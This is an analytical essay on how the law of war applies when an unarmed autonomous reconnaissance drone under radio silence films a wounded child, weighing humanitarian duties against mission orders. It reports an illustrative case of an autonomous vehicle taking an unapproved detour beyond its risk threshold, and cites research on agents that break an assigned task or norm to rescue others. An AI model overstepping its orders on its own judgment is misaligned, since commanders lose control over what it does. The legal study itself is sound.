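# Conflicts between humanitarian duties and mission orders in autonomous military drones

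## The example case and the terms needed to discuss it

An autonomous drone is an uncrewed aircraft that chooses some of its actions in flight without a human deciding each one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, points out in its *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones in armed conflict that most drones carry no weapons and do surveillance or civilian work. A United Nations report reprinted in the ICRC's online casebook gives intelligence, surveillance, targeting and reconnaissance as the primary function of remotely piloted aircraft in conventional wars.

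A drone on reconnaissance may come upon a noncombatant who needs help. Here, a noncombatant is someone the law of war protects, either a civilian or a fighter who can no longer fight because of wounds, sickness or surrender. The drone's mission order, an instruction that sets what it must, may or must not do on a particular flight, may forbid the action that would help. In practice, the people who design the drone, approve it and write its orders largely decide what it will do in that situation, often long before the encounter.

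### The case

The following example is invented, and every number in it is an assumption.

A patrol of six soldiers is hiding from the enemy while an unarmed autonomous drone scouts the area for them. The drone is under radio silence, an order not to transmit, which commanders give so that the enemy cannot detect or locate the sender. It records camera footage and delivers it when it lands. Partway through the flight, the drone films a bleeding child. It will be back at base in 40 minutes. Medics are 25 minutes from the child, but a transmission now could reveal the patrol.

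A radio signal from the drone endangers the patrol indirectly, because it can give away the drone's position. Two receivers some distance apart each measure the direction the signal comes from, and the drone is where the two lines cross. The soldiers may be some way off, but an enemy who finds a scouting drone has good reason to search nearby for the people it is scouting for. Nobody in the example knows how likely the enemy is to find the patrol this way.

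Three actions are open to the drone:

- Action A: stay silent, finish the flight and report the child on return.
- Action B: send one short message now and continue the mission.
- Action C: break off the mission, stay overhead and relay information until help arrives.

The time until medics reach the child is the delay before the drone's report plus the medics' travel time. Under A, that is 40 + 25 = 65 minutes. Under B, the delay is close to zero, so medics arrive after about 25 minutes. C takes the same 25 minutes, but the drone stays above the child and can report to the medics if somebody has moved the child or if the road is blocked. However, C means abandoning the rest of the reconnaissance and sending a series of transmissions over 25 minutes, while B needs only one.

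These sums assume that the medics leave as soon as the report comes in. If the base needs ten minutes to read the report and find a vehicle, A takes 75 minutes and B takes 35, so the gap is still 40 minutes. Under A, the medics may also have to search, because the sighting is more than an hour old when they arrive. The choice between A and B changes the outcome for wounds of intermediate severity, since a child with a slight wound may survive either wait and a child with a very severe one may survive neither.

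### The law that applies

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war, limits how warring parties fight and protects people who are not, or are no longer, fighting. It does not address who was right to go to war. According to the ICRC's *What Is International Humanitarian Law?*, it applies equally to all sides, regardless of who started the fighting or why. The child's protection therefore does not depend on whether either side's cause is just.

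The core treaties are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined. The first covers wounded and sick soldiers on land, the second the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea, the third prisoners of war, and the fourth civilians. Two Additional Protocols of 1977 supplement them, Protocol I for international armed conflicts and Protocol II for non-international ones. Some states have not joined the Protocols, which is one reason customary law matters. Customary law consists of rules that bind because states generally follow them and accept them as law. It can apply where a treaty does not, and in principle it binds all states and, in internal wars, the armed groups as well.

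The rules that govern a war depend largely on its type. An international armed conflict is between two or more states. A non-international (or internal) conflict is between a government and an organised armed group, or between such groups. To count as a non-international conflict, the fighting must reach a certain intensity and the groups must have a certain level of organisation. Riots and isolated acts of violence fall outside IHL. No declaration of war is needed. The ICRC's *How is the term "armed conflict" defined in international humanitarian law?* describes armed conflict as a state of hostilities that exists in fact, whether or not the parties recognise a war.

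The four Conventions apply in full in an international conflict, together with Protocol I if the state has joined it. Far fewer treaty rules apply in an internal conflict. They are found in Article 3, which all four Conventions share, and in Protocol II if the conflict meets its conditions, including that the rebels control some territory. Customary law fills much of this gap. RULAC's *International humanitarian law*, part of an online database of armed conflicts, notes that the customary rules for internal wars are more detailed than the treaties.

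The example doesn't specify which type of war the patrol is in, but the most basic duty, to search for the wounded and give them medical care, applies in both international and internal wars. Henckaerts, in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, marks each rule by the type of conflict in which it applies. The rules on prisoner-of-war status are marked only for international conflicts, and some others are "arguably" applicable in internal ones. The rules on the wounded are marked for both, without the word "arguably". Some armed forces go further by policy. A US military handbook on the website of Louisiana State University (LSU), *Basics of Law of Armed Conflict*, cites a Department of Defense policy that its personnel comply with the law of war in all armed conflicts, "however such conflicts are characterized". A designer who cannot know in which type of war the drone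 will fly can therefore start from the same customary rule for the wounded, though the treaty wording that adds to it will vary.

### Who holds the duties

In Henckaerts's list, the customary duty to search for the wounded falls on "each party to the conflict", meaning each state or organised armed group bound by IHL. States and armed groups are "abstract entities", as the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) puts it, so applying the law depends on human decisions and actions. The ICRC concludes that human commanders and combatants must fulfil the duties that govern the conduct of hostilities, and that they remain accountable for their judgements even when a machine carries out technical steps.

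An operator here is the person who launches, supervises or can redirect the drone. The ICRC holds that drone operators, despite their distance from the fighting, have the same responsibilities as the pilots of crewed aircraft, and that their chain of command is accountable with them. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022), it is undisputed that humans must retain responsibility for autonomous weapons, because machines cannot answer for violations of IHL.

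A later study, SIPRI (2023), found that states seem to agree that IHL does not prohibit people from relying on autonomous functions, within limits, to support and carry out parts of the judgements it requires. Both SIPRI studies concern weapons, and the 2023 finding concerns the rules on attack. Extending them to the care of the wounded is an inference, but it seems safe because a drone cannot stand trial, whether it carries a camera or a missile.

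"The drone's duty" is shorthand for what people must make the drone do. In the example, those people are the commander who ordered silence and the operator who launched the drone, both acting for their party to the conflict. Earlier choices by engineers and officials determined what the drone can do.

As a result, none of these people is watching when the camera finds the child. The ICRC addresses the same difficulty with autonomous weapons, whose users do not know exactly when or where a strike will happen. It says that users must assess every possible strike before they activate the system. Applied to the unarmed drone, this reasoning would require the commander to consider, before take-off, whom the drone might find and what it should do about them, so an order that deals only with the enemy would be incomplete.

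### How much the drone decides

Autonomy comes in degrees. At the low end, a pilot steers the aircraft by radio from take-off to landing. A drone that follows a list of waypoints doesn't need a pilot to steer it, but it makes no choices of its own. Further up, the drone chooses its path and where to point its camera while an operator watches and can step in. Engineers call this having a human "on the loop". With a human "in the loop", the system waits for a human decision before it acts. At the high end, the drone makes the same choices with nobody watching.

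The drone in the example is at the far end of the autonomy scale because it is under radio silence. With its transmitter on, the same aircraft running the same software would have a supervisor. The drone can still receive messages, so the operator could redirect it at any moment, but the operator has no way of learning about the child who would be the reason to do so.

*Meaningful Human Command* (2026), a paper on how soldiers and robots might work together, gives an illustrative story in which an autonomous ground vehicle carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The vehicle has a route, a risk threshold and a statement of what the commander wants to achieve, and it sends the commander periodic updates. When conditions change, it takes an unapproved detour that exceeds the threshold. The commander sees this, agrees that the detour serves the purpose of the mission and tells the vehicle to carry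 on. The story doesn't prove how such a vehicle would perform, but it shows how much a two-way link changes. Without the updates, the vehicle would have exceeded its orders and nobody could have judged whether it was right to do so.

### What reconnaissance orders usually fix

Orders may lawfully be stricter than the law. Under the US handbook, soldiers and marines must comply with the law of armed conflict and any further restrictions in their rules of engagement, the orders that govern when and how they may use force. But an order that forbids something the law requires creates a norm conflict, in which two rules apply and following one means breaking the other.

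Four kinds of rule are typical of reconnaissance, and they bear on the three actions quite differently.

| Rule | Usual purpose | Effect on A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Radio silence | Keeps the enemy from detecting or locating the sender | Permits A; forbids B and C |
| Fixed route | Keeps the drone clear of air defences and friendly aircraft | Permits A and B; forbids C |
| Stay on task | Makes sure that the drone finishes the search | Permits A, and B if the message costs no search time; forbids C |
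| Secrecy of what the drone sees | Hides what the commander knows and is looking for | Limits who may receive the report under A, B or C |

Only the silence order prevents the drone from choosing B, at least if the secrecy rule lets the medics, or someone who can send them, receive the message. C conflicts with three of the four rules.

Secrecy is easy to overlook because it affects the outcome after the drone lands. The figure of 65 minutes for A holds only if somebody at base may pass the child's position to the medics immediately. If the order restricts the recording to intelligence staff, and none of them may share it, the child gets no help even if the drone complies perfectly.

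### Whom the drone helps

Most writing on military autonomy is about attacks. *Collateral Kids* begins its legal problem with a familiar case, in which an enemy leader is in a house, infrared images from a drone show eight people inside, and the drone has missiles ready to fire. The commander must judge whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Children appear in such cases, and in current reporting, as people whom a strike might kill. For example, Costs of War (2026), a research project at Brown University, examines child casualties in Gaza and judges that Israel's use of small tactical drones as weapons there has likely increased civilian harm.

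The debate over autonomous weapons also centres on telling fighters from civilians. Opponents doubt that such weapons can do this, or say that their unpredictability makes them indiscriminate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that the law mainly concerns how people use a weapon. *Programmed to Obey* (2025) observes that the vast majority of the literature examines whether these weapons can satisfy specific rules of IHL. The paper instead examines whether even their lawful use fits the law's humanitarian spirit.

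The drone in the example falls outside this argument because it is unarmed. The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention, so autonomy in navigation alone does not qualify. An unarmed scout cannot breach a rule against attacking the child, but it can leave the child without help, and a design that checks only for forbidden attacks would not flag that as a failure.

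*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from the German defence company Hensoldt and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, includes a scenario close to the example case. An enemy armoured vehicle halts near a school, and a software assistant recommends sending an autonomous drone for a closer look. The drone reports wounded soldiers. The assistant looks up the rules of engagement and the standard procedures, then informs the operator that there is no valid target and that nobody may endanger children or the wounded. The scenario ends without addressing whether anyone should help the wounded.

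The closest research model of the missing step comes from civilian rescue. *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026) describes a simulated rescue vehicle whose user assigns it one victim to save before a deadline, though it may meet others on the way. It can carry at most two people, and taking a short cut through a hazard zone breaks a norm and uses up time, so obeying the assignment can conflict with saving someone else. The drone faces much the same conflict, but its case is harder for two reasons. The rescue vehicle can load a victim itself, whereas the drone can only tell someone who can, and doing so puts at risk six soldiers who do not know that the child exists.

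## What the law of war requires once a wounded child is seen

The law of war requires the party operating the drone to help the child as well as not to harm the child. Most of the rules on helping are qualified duties, meaning that their own wording limits them, for example to what is "possible" or to what military considerations allow.

Which of the following rules bind a party depends on the type of war and on the treaties its state has joined.

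| Rule | Type of war | Whom it covers | What it demands | Words that limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Article 3 | Internal | All wounded and sick | Collect them and care for them | None |
| First Convention, Article 15 | International | Wounded and sick soldiers, and some people attached to armed forces | Search for them, collect them, ensure adequate care | "all possible measures" |
| Fourth Convention, Article 16, first paragraph | International | The wounded, sick and infirm, and expectant mothers | Particular protection and respect | None |
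| Fourth Convention, Article 16, second paragraph | International | The killed and wounded, and others in grave danger | Facilitate the steps taken to find and assist them | "as far as military considerations allow" |
| Protocol I, Article 10, with the definition in Article 8 | International | Wounded and sick, civilian or military, who refrain from hostile acts | Respect and protect them; give medical care with the least possible delay | On care only: "to the fullest extent practicable" |
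| Protocol I, Article 57(1) | International | Civilians | Take constant care to spare them in military operations | None |
| Protocol I, Article 77 | International | Children | Special respect; the care and aid they require | None |
| Protocol II, Article 7 | Internal | All wounded and sick | Same as Protocol I, Article 10 | Same as Protocol I, Article 10 |
| Protocol II, Article 8 | Internal | All wounded and sick | Search for them, collect them, ensure adequate care | "whenever circumstances permit"; "all possible measures" |
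| Customary Rule 109 | Both | All wounded and sick | Search for, collect and evacuate them | "whenever circumstances permit"; "all possible measures" |
| Customary Rule 110 | Both | All wounded and sick | Medical care with the least possible delay | "to the fullest extent practicable" |
| Customary Rule 135 | Both | Children affected by armed conflict | Special respect and protection | None |

### How the rules fit together

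Common Article 3 does not expressly limit the duty to collect the wounded, but it cannot oblige a party to collect someone it cannot reach. Protocol II, which supplements it, and customary Rule 109 both expressly limit the duty to search. The ICRC updated its commentary on common Article 3 in 2025. According to *If it ain't broke, don't fix it* (Fortin, 2026), the important changes mainly concern coalitions, support from one party to another, and gender and marginalised groups. Earlier readings of the duty to the wounded therefore probably still stand.

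Article 15 of the First Convention does not cover the child, because that Convention protects soldiers and certain people attached to armed forces. The table includes it to show an oddity in the 1949 treaties, which require more for a wounded soldier than for a wounded child. If a wounded enemy soldier lay beside the child in an international war, the party would have to take all possible measures to find and collect the soldier. For the child, the second paragraph of Article 16 of the Fourth Convention requires the party only to facilitate the steps taken to search for the wounded, and only as far as military considerations allow. The usual explanation is that the drafters regarded the rescue of civilians as a job for civilian authorities, with the army letting them through. That arrangement doesn't work when only a military drone has seen the child.

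The 1977 *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949* (Protocol I) closed most of the gap. Under Article 8, any soldier or civilian who needs medical care and refrains from hostile acts counts as wounded or sick. The ICRC uses a similarly broad definition in its casebook. Article 10 gives all of them the same claim to protection and care, "to whichever Party they belong".

However, some important military powers have not joined Protocol I. According to the encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*, 175 states had ratified the protocol by June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Turkey did not sign. Several of these six countries are major makers of military drones.

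Customary law matters most for states that the relevant treaties do not bind. Its numbered rules come from an ICRC study, and *Study on customary international humanitarian law* (Henckaerts, 2005) summarises them. Rule 109 applies "without adverse distinction", so the child has the same claim to search and evacuation as a soldier. The ICRC's *COVID-19 and IHL* also states the duty for wounded and sick persons in general. The ICRC study is not a treaty, and the US government has questioned its methods, but the duty to care for the wounded is among its least controversial findings.

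The rules on children add little to the general duties toward the wounded. Article 77 of Protocol I obliges parties to give children the care and aid they require, and its wording does not limit this duty. But the ICRC's edition of the Protocols places the article in a section headed "Treatment of persons in the power of a Party to the conflict", which suggests that the drafters mainly had in mind children whom a party already holds or governs. Article 10 and Rule 110 allow medics to distinguish between patients only on medical grounds, so a child with a slight wound does not go ahead of a dying soldier.

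Article 57(1) covers more than attacks, because "military operations" include movements and reconnaissance flights. The commander must therefore consider whether a flight could hurt civilians, for instance by drawing fire onto a village. It is doubtful whether the duty to "spare" civilians extends to rescuing a child someone else wounded.

### Respect and protect

To respect wounded people is to refrain from harming them. To protect them is to take active steps on their behalf.

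The ICRC's *Reaffirming the obligation to protect medical facilities and support their functioning* (2025) states that the duty to respect a hospital covers more than the ban on attacking it. Just Security's article *Technology and the ICRC's GC IV 2025 Commentary* adds that a cyber operation that disables medical equipment or deletes patient data breaches the duty even if nobody fires a shot. The same reasoning should apply to people trying to reach the wounded. A patrol that turned back medics for no good reason would breach its duty to respect the child. A drone that flies on without reporting the child obstructs nobody, so the question is whether its silence breaches the duty to protect.

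Article 16 and Article 10 both state the duties to respect and protect without a limit. Military considerations do not limit the duty to respect, so no mission, however important, would permit the patrol to harm the child. Protection is more complicated because later wording limits particular steps, such as searching and medical care. A party can therefore argue that a step was impossible at a given moment, but it cannot argue that the child had no claim to protection during the mission.

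In the example, a good reason for staying silent for 40 minutes would excuse only those 40 minutes. Once the drone has landed, telling the medics no longer requires a transmission from the drone that could endanger the patrol, so the duty to provide care with the least possible delay applies in full. If the recording then waits overnight for an analyst, the party needs a separate excuse for that delay.

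The limiting phrases also differ in breadth. "Military considerations" is the broadest, and could include the secrecy or success of an operation. "Possible" and "practicable" concern what the party can actually do. However, Sparrow, McLaughlin and Howard (2017), in *Naval robots and rescue*, write that the law does not expect rescuers to attempt a theoretically possible rescue if it would pose an unacceptable and disproportionate risk to their lives and to the military capability of their vessel. The danger to the six soldiers therefore counts under any of these phrases. A commander who only wants to finish the reconnaissance sooner has a weak case under "possible", and could make a somewhat better one under "military considerations".

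### The 2025 commentary and Article 16

The ICRC publishes commentaries that explain the Geneva Conventions article by article. Its first commentary on the Fourth Convention appeared in 1958, and a new one replaced it in 2025. The commentaries do not bind states, whose own practice carries more weight. Just Security assesses the new commentary very positively overall, but criticises its treatment of data as property for relying too heavily on the ICRC's own publications.

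According to the commentary, Article 16 applies to the whole population of the countries in conflict, including a state's own nationals, because it belongs to Part II of the Fourth Convention, whereas most of the Convention protects people in the hands of a state that is not their own. The commander therefore does not need to know which side the child belongs to.

The commentary also says that readers must interpret the treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in light of the treaty's purpose. The ICRC's *Protecting civilians in good faith* (2025) says the protective logic of the Conventions is "unmistakable" in their titles, content and drafting history. Henckaerts, who led the work on the commentary, says that states must adapt their interpretations to new technology so that the protections still serve their purpose.

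Applying this method to Article 16 suggests that "facilitate" can include passing on a position. In 1949, an army might have helped a search party by opening a road. Sending medics the child's location helps in much the same way if they would set out once they had it. The method also suggests that a commander who relies on the phrase "as far as military considerations allow" should be able to name the consideration, such as the risk that the enemy will find the patrol. A general preference for secrecy would not be enough. Both points are inferences from the commentary's approach.

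Even if nobody is searching for this child, the first paragraph of Article 16 requires particular protection for the wounded, and Rule 109 requires the party to search. It therefore makes little practical difference whether the article's duty to facilitate "the steps taken" to search for the wounded also applies. Read literally, it does not, because there is no search to facilitate. That reading has some force, since the text normally comes first in treaty interpretation.

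Just Security adds that an interpretation must "pass the straight face test". It would be hard to argue with a straight face that every drone must break radio silence for every injury it films, or that a party may film a bleeding child, land the drone and delete the recording.

### Whether a sighting changes what is possible

Before the flight, the party knows only that there may be wounded people somewhere in the area, and nobody would expect it to search every field with the enemy nearby. After the sighting, it knows where one wounded child is. The search, which is the demanding part of the duty, is over, and only a message and a 25-minute journey remain.

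The ICRC's 2017 commentary on the Second Convention, which Sparrow and colleagues quote, supports the view that seeing a wounded child changes what the law requires. According to the commentary, a party must decide in good faith which measures are possible, using the information "reasonably available" to its commanders on the spot or nearby and to its other organs. The 2025 commentary takes a similar approach to the duty to ensure that other parties respect the Fourth Convention. The extent of that duty depends partly on what a state knows and on its capacity to act, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Key Common Provisions and Protection of Civilians in the 2025 Commentary* explains.

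In the example, however, nobody will see the images for 40 minutes. It still seems better to count them as "reasonably available" to the commander, within limits. Although information that no person has seen cannot guide anyone's decision, the party owns the drone, wrote its instructions and could have told it to report casualties. But if the silence is justified, the commander can get the information early only by endangering the patrol, and that danger is one of the circumstances that determine what is possible.

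So seeing the child expands the duty, but it does not establish that the drone must transmit at once. It rules out some excuses, because the commander can easily prepare for casualties before take-off. For example, the drone could mark the relevant seconds of its recording so that staff at the base see the child first. If this saved the ten minutes they might otherwise spend reading the report, the medics would arrive after 65 minutes rather than 75, without the drone sending a radio signal.

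If seeing a casualty creates duties, this reading could perversely encourage a party to leave out the software that recognises wounded people. But a party acting in good faith can hardly plead ignorance that it arranged itself. On EJIL: Talk!'s account, the 2025 commentary also supports holding a state responsible for structural failures of protection, including regular inaction and tolerance of civilian harm. Missing one child may be an error, but a fleet that films wounded civilians every week without anyone ever passing on their positions comes much closer to such a failure.

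### A child in territory the party does not control

Article 16 binds each party to the conflict regardless of who holds the ground, whereas other parts of the Fourth Convention apply only in a state's own territory or in territory it occupies. Rule 109 also has no territorial limit. The child is therefore still legally protected in no man's land and behind enemy lines.

The duty to provide medical care depends much more on control. The ICRC's casebook assigns it to the party that has the wounded in its power. A party that has only seen the child from the air does not have the child in its power in any ordinary sense, but it must still respect the child and take whatever steps it can towards search and evacuation.

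If the party holds the ground, it can send medics. If neither side holds it, the medics may need a local ceasefire before they can go in. If the enemy holds it, the party may only be able to tell someone who can reach the child. Sparrow and colleagues include neutral and enemy forces among those to whom an uncrewed system could report a casualty at sea. Article 17 of the Fourth Convention also requires opposing parties to try to agree on the removal of wounded people and children from besieged or encircled areas.

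A message to the enemy would confirm that somebody has been watching, which is a drawback for a hidden patrol. The party could wait until the patrol has left, or pass the message through a neutral organisation, but both take time that the child may not have. The example places medics 25 minutes away, and they could presumably get through, but it does not specify who controls the area.

### The naval argument about machines that cannot help

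The discussion so far has assumed that the drone can use a radio. Sparrow and colleagues ask what happens to the duty when a machine has no means of helping. They write about war at sea, where Article 18 of the Second Geneva Convention requires parties, after each engagement, to take "all possible measures" to search for and collect the shipwrecked, wounded and sick.

A crewed warship that sinks an enemy vessel can usually pick up survivors once the fighting stops, but an uncrewed vessel can do so only if somebody has built it to. If no other vessel can arrive in time, there may be no "possible" measures to take, and the party can leave people to drown without breaking the rule. Sparrow and colleagues point out that, in practice, the party would still not have to help the people in the water if one said instead that the duty survives and the party has an excuse.

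They give four reasons for preserving the practice of rescue. Anyone who goes to sea may one day need it, while most ships will seldom have to provide it. Families need to know what happened to their relatives and to recover the dead. The practice gives people in the water reason to hope, which is good in itself even if no ship comes. Finally, rescuing an enemy sailor recognises that, once helpless, the sailor is just another human being in need.

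Machines without any rescue capacity would erode the practice of rescue at sea while making war safer for the side that owns them. The engineers who could prevent this are unlikely ever to be adrift themselves, so they have little personal reason to think about rescue. Sparrow and colleagues want people to expect rescue capacity from the start, because the first few designs will shape what people demand of later ones. They conclude that designers have a moral obligation to give uncrewed naval systems above a certain size at least some capacity to assist.

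They also set out the case against their own view. Few people have thought it a design fault that mines, torpedoes and cruise missiles do not rescue anyone, and many strike aircraft can do little for survivors either. A machine is a tool, so the duty to rescue falls on the party to the conflict, which does not have to use any particular weapon to fulfil it. Even if designers do have some obligation, other considerations might outweigh it. A submarine that surfaces or transmits may reveal its position, and rescue equipment makes a vessel heavier, slower and more expensive.

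On mines and torpedoes, they reply that these weapons destroy themselves when they strike, whereas many uncrewed vessels will remain nearby after an attack. Until recently, only crewed ships and aircraft could rescue people, so nobody had reason to ask whether a weapon should. They can accept that machines are tools and still keep their conclusion, because humans who fight through machines need machines that allow them to meet their own duties. On cost, they answer that moral limits on war exist to make armed forces do things they would otherwise avoid. An uncrewed vessel that takes a risk to save someone also puts no crew in danger, though an exception remains possible where losing the vessel would endanger other people.

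The moral argument is more convincing than the legal one. Article 18 requires a party to take the measures that are possible, which is different from requiring it to make more measures possible, and the long history of mines suggests that states have never read the article as requiring both. Sparrow and colleagues grant that this history is a problem for a direct legal argument, but they find that the argument has "some force", at least for systems that stay at sea for long periods and exceed a certain tonnage. For readers who doubt it, they suggest treating the obligation as a new one that rests on the same reasons as the old.

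### From sea to land

The duty to search for the wounded begins earlier on land than at sea, where it begins after each engagement. On land, the First Convention requires parties to search "at all times", and the customary rule applies "whenever circumstances permit". The hidden patrol therefore has this duty even while the battle continues, although the enemy's presence may limit what it can do.

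Other differences weaken the argument. Even a healthy sailor left in the sea will probably die, and the nearest ship may be the only hope, whereas a neighbour or a parent may find a child on land. The idea of mutual insurance also fits less well, since the child did not choose to share the risks of war and will never be in a position to rescue the soldiers. But the argument from common humanity fits better than it does at sea, because the child was never an enemy.

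The size threshold matters less for a small scout than it seems. Sparrow and colleagues favour larger vessels partly because these have room for life rafts or survivors. A drone doesn't need that room to report a position, the only rescue role they consider plausible for aircraft. They also say that strike aircraft can typically notify nearby ships of survivors and are morally obliged to do so when they can. The scout in the example is in much the same position. It already has a camera and a transmitter, so a designer would need to add little besides software that recognises a casualty and prepares a report.

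The argument fits this case least well in its claim that an uncrewed system "risks no lives", which is true only when nothing but the machine is in danger. A transmission from the scout could lead the enemy to six people, and Sparrow and colleagues allow an exception for this kind of case. Their argument therefore supports building drones that can report the wounded, but it does not show that this drone must report now.

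It also assumes that the machine's hardware decides what is possible, but in the example an order does. If "possible" means whatever the order allows, a commander could remove the duty by forbidding rescue, much as a designer could by leaving out the radio. This danger is real, because commanders have issued orders against rescue before, including the German navy's Laconia Order of 1942.

### Why a drone that helps is not a medical aircraft

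Under action C, the drone would stop scouting and stay above the child until help arrived. It would be doing humanitarian work, yet the enemy could still lawfully treat it as a military target.

According to Just Security, the 2025 commentary counts uncrewed aerial vehicles as aircraft under Article 22 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects medical aircraft, so lacking a crew does not by itself rule out protection. The commentary treats remotely controlled and autonomous ground vehicles the same way under Article 21, if they travel in convoy and are used only for medical transport, whether permanently or temporarily. Such ground vehicles already operate in Ukraine, and developers are working on uncrewed aircraft that could evacuate the wounded.

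Article 22 protects aircraft that a party uses exclusively to remove the wounded or to carry medical staff and equipment, and only while they fly at heights, at times and on routes that all the parties concerned have agreed. A reconnaissance drone does not qualify, because it was sent to find the enemy and has no such agreement. Under radio silence, it could not help arrange one.

A new instruction from the operator would not be enough to turn the drone into a medical aircraft in mid-flight. Protocol I recognises temporary medical transports, but they must serve medical purposes exclusively throughout the assignment. Article 28 also forbids medical aircraft to collect or transmit intelligence, or to carry equipment intended for that purpose. The drone carries a camera to find enemy soldiers, and its memory may already hold pictures of them.

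Article 28 bars even genuine medical aircraft from searching for the wounded where the two sides' forces are in contact, or over territory the enemy controls, unless the enemy has agreed beforehand. The rule is easier to understand from the enemy's side, because an aircraft circling slowly in search of casualties looks just like one searching for targets.

The drone may not pose as a medical aircraft. Annex I of Protocol I sets out a light signal, a radio signal and a form of electronic identification for medical aircraft, and Article 38 prohibits their improper use. If reconnaissance drones began to broadcast these signals whenever they met a casualty, enemies would soon stop trusting them, putting real medical flights at risk.

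This affects the choice between B and C. Under C, the drone hovers above the child. An enemy who fires at it must still take the child's safety into account, but a missed shot or falling wreckage could hit the child. Under B, the drone sends its message and leaves. Neither action needs protected status to be lawful, because any military aircraft may report a casualty.

A party that wants legal protection for drones that help the wounded must set them aside for that work. A drone that only searches for casualties may still not qualify, because Protocol I defines medical transportation as carrying patients, medical or religious personnel, or medical equipment and supplies.

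## What a mission order can forbid and when the conflict is real

An order that stops a drone from helping a wounded child can look as though it contradicts the law of war when it doesn't. Four questions separate real conflicts from apparent ones:

1. Is the order lawful?
2. Does the humanitarian duty apply on these facts?
3. Do the words that qualify the duty already leave room for the order?
4. Is there an action that satisfies both the order and the duty?

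An order and a duty truly conflict only when the order is lawful, the duty applies, the duty's wording leaves no room for the order, and no available action satisfies both. In question 1, "lawful" refers to the order as written, for the situations its author had in mind. A sensible order can still conflict with a duty in a situation nobody foresaw, which questions 2 to 4 cover.

### How two rules come to conflict

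A norm conflict occurs when obeying one rule means breaking another. *Classifying Norm Conflicts using Learned Semantic Representations* (Aires, Granada and colleagues, 2019), a study of software that looks for contradictions in contracts, lists several causes taken from the legal scholar Sadat-Akhavi. In the simplest case, one rule requires an act that another forbids. Two rules can also require contrary acts, as when one order sends the drone along its route and another keeps it above the child.

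A conflict is harder to spot when one rule forbids a step needed to obey another. In Sadat-Akhavi's example, a state's ships must assist anyone in danger in area X but must not enter area X. Each rule looks reasonable on its own. The scout's orders create the same problem. The order to keep radio silence isn't about the wounded, but the drone must transmit to report the child at once.

Sadat-Akhavi adds a cause of conflict that matters for how commanders word their orders. A rule may forbid a necessary consequence of what another rule requires, as when a state must replace the rails on a line without hampering the goods traffic on it. If the commander's order were "do not reveal the patrol's position" instead of "do not transmit", it would forbid action B, the single short message, only if that message would give the patrol away, which in the example is possible but not certain. This wording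 could allow the message when the danger is small, but somebody has to estimate the danger, and the drone knows very little about the enemy's receivers.

Engineers can also create a conflict by accident. If they encode the qualified duty to the wounded as "always report a casualty immediately" and the silence order as "never transmit", the drone's instructions will contradict each other even where the law and the order do not.

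### Orders that nobody may give or obey

IHL ranks above any mission order, so a commander may not authorise what the law forbids or cancel what it requires.

Under customary Rule 154, every combatant has a duty to disobey a manifestly unlawful order. Lawyers usually take "manifestly unlawful" to mean obviously unlawful to an ordinary soldier. Under Rule 155, a superior's order does not excuse a subordinate who knew the act was unlawful, or who should have known because it was manifestly so. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows the excuse only if the person had a legal obligation to obey and did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

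Article 33 covers only the crimes that the court can try, and the Statute does not list a failure to collect the wounded as a separate war crime. An operator who obeys a doubtful silence order is therefore unlikely to be tried there, though the party to the conflict may still have breached its duty.

An order never to help or report the wounded is manifestly unlawful because it cancels the duty in every situation, even when helping would be easy and safe. An order to keep silent for one hour passes question 1, since it is meant to keep six people alive and leaves everyone free to help afterwards.

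Some orders are harder to classify. A commander might forbid transmissions on every flight out of habit, even on safe flights. Another might order only an hour of silence, while a secrecy rule permanently keeps the recording from the medics. Neither order mentions the wounded, but the silence and the secrecy rule together have the same effect as an order never to help them.

The rules on refusal depend on a person who receives the order and can recognise what is wrong with it. A drone cannot do this, so any refusal has to come earlier, from the operator who loads the order or the engineer who writes the software. An operator or engineer told to make the drone ignore all casualties should treat that instruction as they would a spoken order to ignore all casualties themselves.

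### The Laconia Order

The closest historical case of an operational rule against rescue comes from the Second World War. On 12 September 1942, the German submarine U-156 sank the British liner Laconia off West Africa. Bennett (2011), in *The 1942 Laconia Order*, counts 1,800 Italian prisoners of war, 80 civilians and 428 British and Polish soldiers on board. When the submarine's commander, Werner Hartenstein, realised this, he called in other submarines. They towed lifeboats, treated the wounded and displayed Red Cross flags. An American bomber attacked them anyway, causing many casualties among the survivors and damaging one submarine. According to *How a US War Crime Against a German Rescue Mission Helped Exonerate* (2025), 1,113 people survived and at least 1,658 died.

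On 17 September, Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the submarine fleet, forbade his crews to rescue survivors. The version of the order in the British report *Trial of Karl-Heinz Moehle* bans pulling people from the water, righting capsized lifeboats and giving survivors food or water. The stated reason was that rescue runs counter to the destruction of enemy ships and crews. Crews could still pick up survivors whose statements would be important for the boat.

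Dönitz had grounds to fear for his submarines, which are easy targets on the surface. But the order applied even when no enemy was near, and it had no end date. The exception for useful survivors also suggests that danger was not the only concern, since rescuing them exposed a submarine just as much as rescuing anyone else.

After the war, prosecutors at the International Military Tribunal in Nuremberg accused Dönitz of ordering his crews to kill survivors. The tribunal found that the evidence did not prove this with enough certainty, but it called the orders "undoubtedly ambiguous" and said they deserved the strongest censure. Dönitz may have been warned about the wording. A trial transcript published by Harvard Law School contains an earlier statement in which he took personal responsibility for the telegram because two captains, Godt and Hessler, had considered it ambiguous or liable to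 be misinterpreted.

The tribunal did find that he had broken the 1936 London Protocol, which barred submarines from sinking a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe, unless the ship refused to stop or resisted a search. The defence argued that a submarine's security comes before rescue and that aircraft had made rescue impossible. According to the text on the website PHDN, the judges answered that this might be so, but that a commander who cannot rescue must let the merchant ship pass.

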